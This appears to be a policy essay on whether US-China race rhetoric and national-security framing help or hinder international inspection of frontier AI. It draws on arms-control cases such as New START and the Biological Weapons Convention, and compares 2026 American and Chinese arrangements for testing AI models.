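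Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that the damage goes further, because talk of a race changes how officials, companies and the public in both countries understand the whole relationship, and risks a cycle of mistrust. An article in The Wire China argues that the idea of a winner-takes-all race "hamstrings" global cooperation on AI. But it also mentions American experts who think export controls have made it harder to work with China on governing AI. Those controls keep China from buying the best American chips, which gives Chinese officials a reason to distrust Washington even without talk of a race.

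In September 2026, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about calls to slow the development of advanced AI. The ministry's spokesman replied that spreading threat narratives would only disrupt global governance of AI. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the spokesman was responding to the framing and took no position on slowing down. But Zhao also noted that the most prominent proposal, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Beijing could object to those measures however the proposal was worded.

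These critics make a plausible case that race rhetoric worsens relations, but they give no example of a government that would have admitted inspectors if its leaders had spoken differently. To isolate the effect of words, a researcher could describe the same inspection to two randomly chosen groups, telling one that America is racing China and the other that AI could cause accidents in any country, and then compare their support for it. This would measure only public opinion, though, and the officials who decide whether to admit inspectors also read intelligence reports.

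### Using security to open doors

Companies own most of the advanced chips and models in the United States, so the government can't offer anyone access to them until it persuades or compels the companies. Treating AI as a security matter might help it do so. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suspected that a sense of emergency might create support for monitoring every powerful AI system, which they thought ordinary politics would never do.

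In the spring of 2026 the White House drafted an executive order under which AI companies would voluntarily share new models with the government before releasing them. Officials worried that models like Anthropic's Mythos, which was extremely good at hacking, could threaten national security and the economy, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). On May 21, hours before the signing ceremony, Trump called it off. He told reporters "We're leading China" and said he did not want to get in the way of that. On June 2 he signed a slimmer version that cut the government's time to test a new model from ninety days to thirty (Sheehan, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, 2026).

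Fear of hackers therefore led to some access for testers, but fear of losing to China apparently cut the time allowed for it by two-thirds. The testers were American officials, so the proposal did not involve showing anything to a rival. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, opponents argued that a voluntary review could harden into a licensing system, slow American companies down and give China the lead. One of its sources had a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". If the source was right, the framing could still have mattered by giving Trump a respectable reason for something he wanted to do anyway. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, opponents of regulation have an almost irresistible argument.

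Neither fear concerned a danger that the United States shared with China. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, thought the difference between shared and unshared dangers was decisive. His dissertation, whose abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, is about why states repeatedly fail to act against threats to human survival. He called this "macrosecuritization failure". Macrosecuritization means treating something as a threat to a group much larger than one nation, in this case all of humanity.

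No world body has the authority and the means to act for humanity, so in Sears's account the great powers decide. Their leaders have room to agree on extraordinary measures if they think mostly of humanity's survival, but if they think mostly of national survival, each fears the others more than the common danger. Sears thought three things influence which view prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence the promoters of each view have at home, and what the leaders themselves believe about threats.

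On this view, security framing can help or hinder inspection, depending on whose survival is at stake. But Sears did not treat framing as the only cause. If power is shifting quickly between two states, their leaders may fear each other however they describe the danger, and their words may only reflect that fear.

Appeals to protect humanity as a whole also have a discouraging record. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that many people have tried to have nuclear weapons and climate change treated as threats to everyone, and that none has succeeded so far. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, argues that rivalry between great powers shaped the language of national security, which then obscured the case for protecting humanity from nuclear war. Part of the proposed remedy is to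 restore relations between the great powers, which suggests that language better suited to protecting humanity might not take hold until those relations improve.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears, puts more weight on timing. According to the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people disagreed about the atomic bomb when it was new. Leading scientists wanted international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defenses around the bomb, and giving it up had become difficult. If AI follows the same course, an appeal to shared danger would have to persuade leaders while experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

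Even a successful appeal wouldn't remove the secrets. One of Sears's cases, the Biological Weapons Convention, still has no routine inspections. Two governments can believe a weapon threatens everyone and still not want each other's officers in their laboratories.

### Secrets and the uncertain middle

Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out how leaders talk. It fits well with Moscow's acceptance of inspectors in Antarctica, where there was little for them to see.

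Jane Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), allows for changing beliefs. She examines why rivals sometimes accept intrusive monitoring and sometimes settle for reports that each side writes about itself. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She still treats exposure as a serious drawback. In February 1988, for example, George Shultz told a White House meeting that the United States would have to weigh "the intrusiveness of inspections we require" against the effect on its own security.

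Vaynman also considers uncertainty about whether the other side would cheat. If a state is confident that its rival will show restraint, the two can hold back informally and avoid the burden of monitoring. If it is confident that the rival will cheat, it signs no agreement. New doubts can lead to an agreement in either case. A state that used to trust its rival now wants a written agreement with a modest exchange of information, which she calls hedging. A state that used to expect cheating now sees some chance of cooperation and may take it if intensive monitoring is possible, which she calls risking.

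In an example with invented numbers, mutual restraint is worth 10 to state A if its rival is honest. If the rival cheats, A loses 10 with no monitoring, 5 if the two sides exchange data, and nothing if inspectors catch the cheating in time. Exchanging data also lowers A's payoff by 1 because of what it reveals, and admitting inspectors lowers it by 3. With no restraint, A gets 0.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Exchange of data | Inspections | A's best choice |
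|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 7.5 | 6 | Informal restraint |
| 30% | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | Exchange of data |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 1 | Inspections |
| 90% | −8 | −4.5 | −2 | No agreement |

More suspicion makes inspections more attractive up to a point, and then makes any agreement unattractive. Leaders who raise their officials' estimate of the chance of cheating from 30 to 60 percent create a demand for inspectors, but raising it further to 90 percent removes that demand. The premise that frightened governments insist on proof may therefore hold for moderately frightened governments but not for very frightened ones.

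Security talk could also increase the loss A expects from admitting inspectors, by making a visit seem more revealing. If that loss rose from 3 to 5, inspections would be worth −1 to A when the chance of cheating is 60 percent, and A would prefer no agreement.

Framing could matter in this way, but Vaynman does not claim that speeches drive these beliefs. She points to political upheaval, such as a change of leader or unrest. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were trying to interpret Reagan's troubles at home, and on September 10, 1987, Reagan's advisers argued about whether the new leaders in Moscow really meant to cooperate. She thinks such doubts probably helped make the INF Treaty possible. Each government could see that the other was in political trouble, whatever they had been saying about each other.

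### Companies' secrets

If secrets alone can block inspection, commercial secrets with little connection to war should sometimes block it. The best-known test is the attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits from an international body. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk without doing much to catch cheats. American drug companies had opposed routine visits, partly because a sample of a microbe can reveal years of research.

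Commercial secrecy alone doesn't explain why Washington rejected the protocol. Washington was also protecting its biodefense work, and European governments supported the protocol even though their countries had large drug companies too. American chemical companies, by contrast, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and lets international inspectors visit ordinary commercial plants, including American ones. The companies helped shape the treaty's rules for protecting their trade secrets. Trade secrets can evidently make inspection unpopular, but they don't always stop it when companies have a say in what inspectors may see and record.

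AI companies have already accepted some outside scrutiny. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both called Trump's order on testing new models an important step when he signed it, even though they own highly valuable commercial secrets. But the testing was voluntary, and the government doesn't compete with them. They might have reacted very differently to inspectors from a competitor.

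### New START

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia shows that inspections can stop even when the subject being inspected stays the same. The treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

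Both governments had always regarded these missiles and bombers as matters of national security, but they had let each other's inspectors in for nine years, as they had under the INF Treaty. The secrets on the bases hardly changed, but the war changed what an enemy might do with the information. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian base for long-range bombers in December 2022. When Vladimir Putin announced the suspension, he accused NATO of helping with such attacks and asked why its members should now be allowed to inspect Russian bases. This is close to Coe and Vaynman's explanation, in which a visit becomes more dangerous as the visitors become more willing to use what they learn.

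Moscow also promised to keep to the limits on warheads after the suspension. If it meant this, it had no violation to hide from inspectors. It may have had another motive, such as gaining leverage over American support for Ukraine.

The language had grown harsher as well. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, quotes an interview from the same month in which Putin claimed that the West's one goal was to break up the Russian Federation. The war and the talk of national survival came at the same time, so the case can't show which of them ended the inspectors' access. Perkovich recalls an old gibe that countries can agree on arms control only when relations are good enough that they don't need it. He thinks this is only part of the story, and that restraint in arms and better relations reinforce each other. Under New START, worsening relations and the loss of inspections seem to have reinforced each other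 too, since each side also lost a regular means of reassuring itself about the other.

### Inspectors from home

In 2026, several people gained or were promised access to AI companies' secrets while governments were describing AI as a contest between nations. All of these people were to work for the companies' own governments or for independent organizations.

Amodei's proposal would give outsiders the most access to a laboratory. Zhao told The Indian Express that an outside evaluator would have the same access as an employee while a model was in training, and could test whether it had crossed agreed danger thresholds. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor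 and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it.

Chinese regulators have legal powers that their American counterparts lack. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China may have to let them inspect its training data and algorithms. Before release, it must also ask its model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable, according to Sheehan. Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI. These requirements were mainly meant to stop models from producing content that breaks China's rules on information.

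| Arrangement | Who looks | What they can see | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| American order of June 2026 | Government agencies | New models, thirty days before release | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent outsiders | Models during training, with an employee's access | Company pledge |
| White House accord | Outside auditors | Companies' internal controls | Voluntary |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Chinese regulators | Training data and algorithms of public services | Binding |

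A Chinese inspector in Anthropic's offices would see the same weights and training methods as an embedded evaluator. The company can admit the evaluator because it expects him not to share what he learns with competitors or foreign governments, so the secrets alone do not make inspection impossible. A secret blocks inspection when the inspector has the ability and motive to use it, so most of the resistance to foreign inspectors comes from the rivalry between governments. Framing can strengthen that resistance by extending distrust to people who do not work for the rival, as the dispute over Trump's order suggests.

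Chinese companies largely caught up with American ones while living under these rules. Sheehan uses this to dispute the claim that regulation would make the United States lose its lead. He attributes part of the Chinese companies' success to talent, large technology companies and regulations that officials kept adjusting, so their success doesn't show that the inspections had no drawbacks. But it makes it harder to argue that a country must choose between inspecting its AI companies and competing with its rival.

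These domestic inspections could eventually help with an international agreement, because they create records and train people to check AI companies. For now, they would do very little to reassure a rival. Washington has no reason to accept a Chinese regulator's word that a Chinese company kept to a limit, and Beijing would have similar doubts about an auditor hired by an American company. A foreign government also can't judge what a test proves without knowing its rules, and even Americans could not see the terms of the US government's own testing program. In a September 2026 letter released by ARI (2026), a group of policy organizations asked Trump to publish the program's confidential framework.
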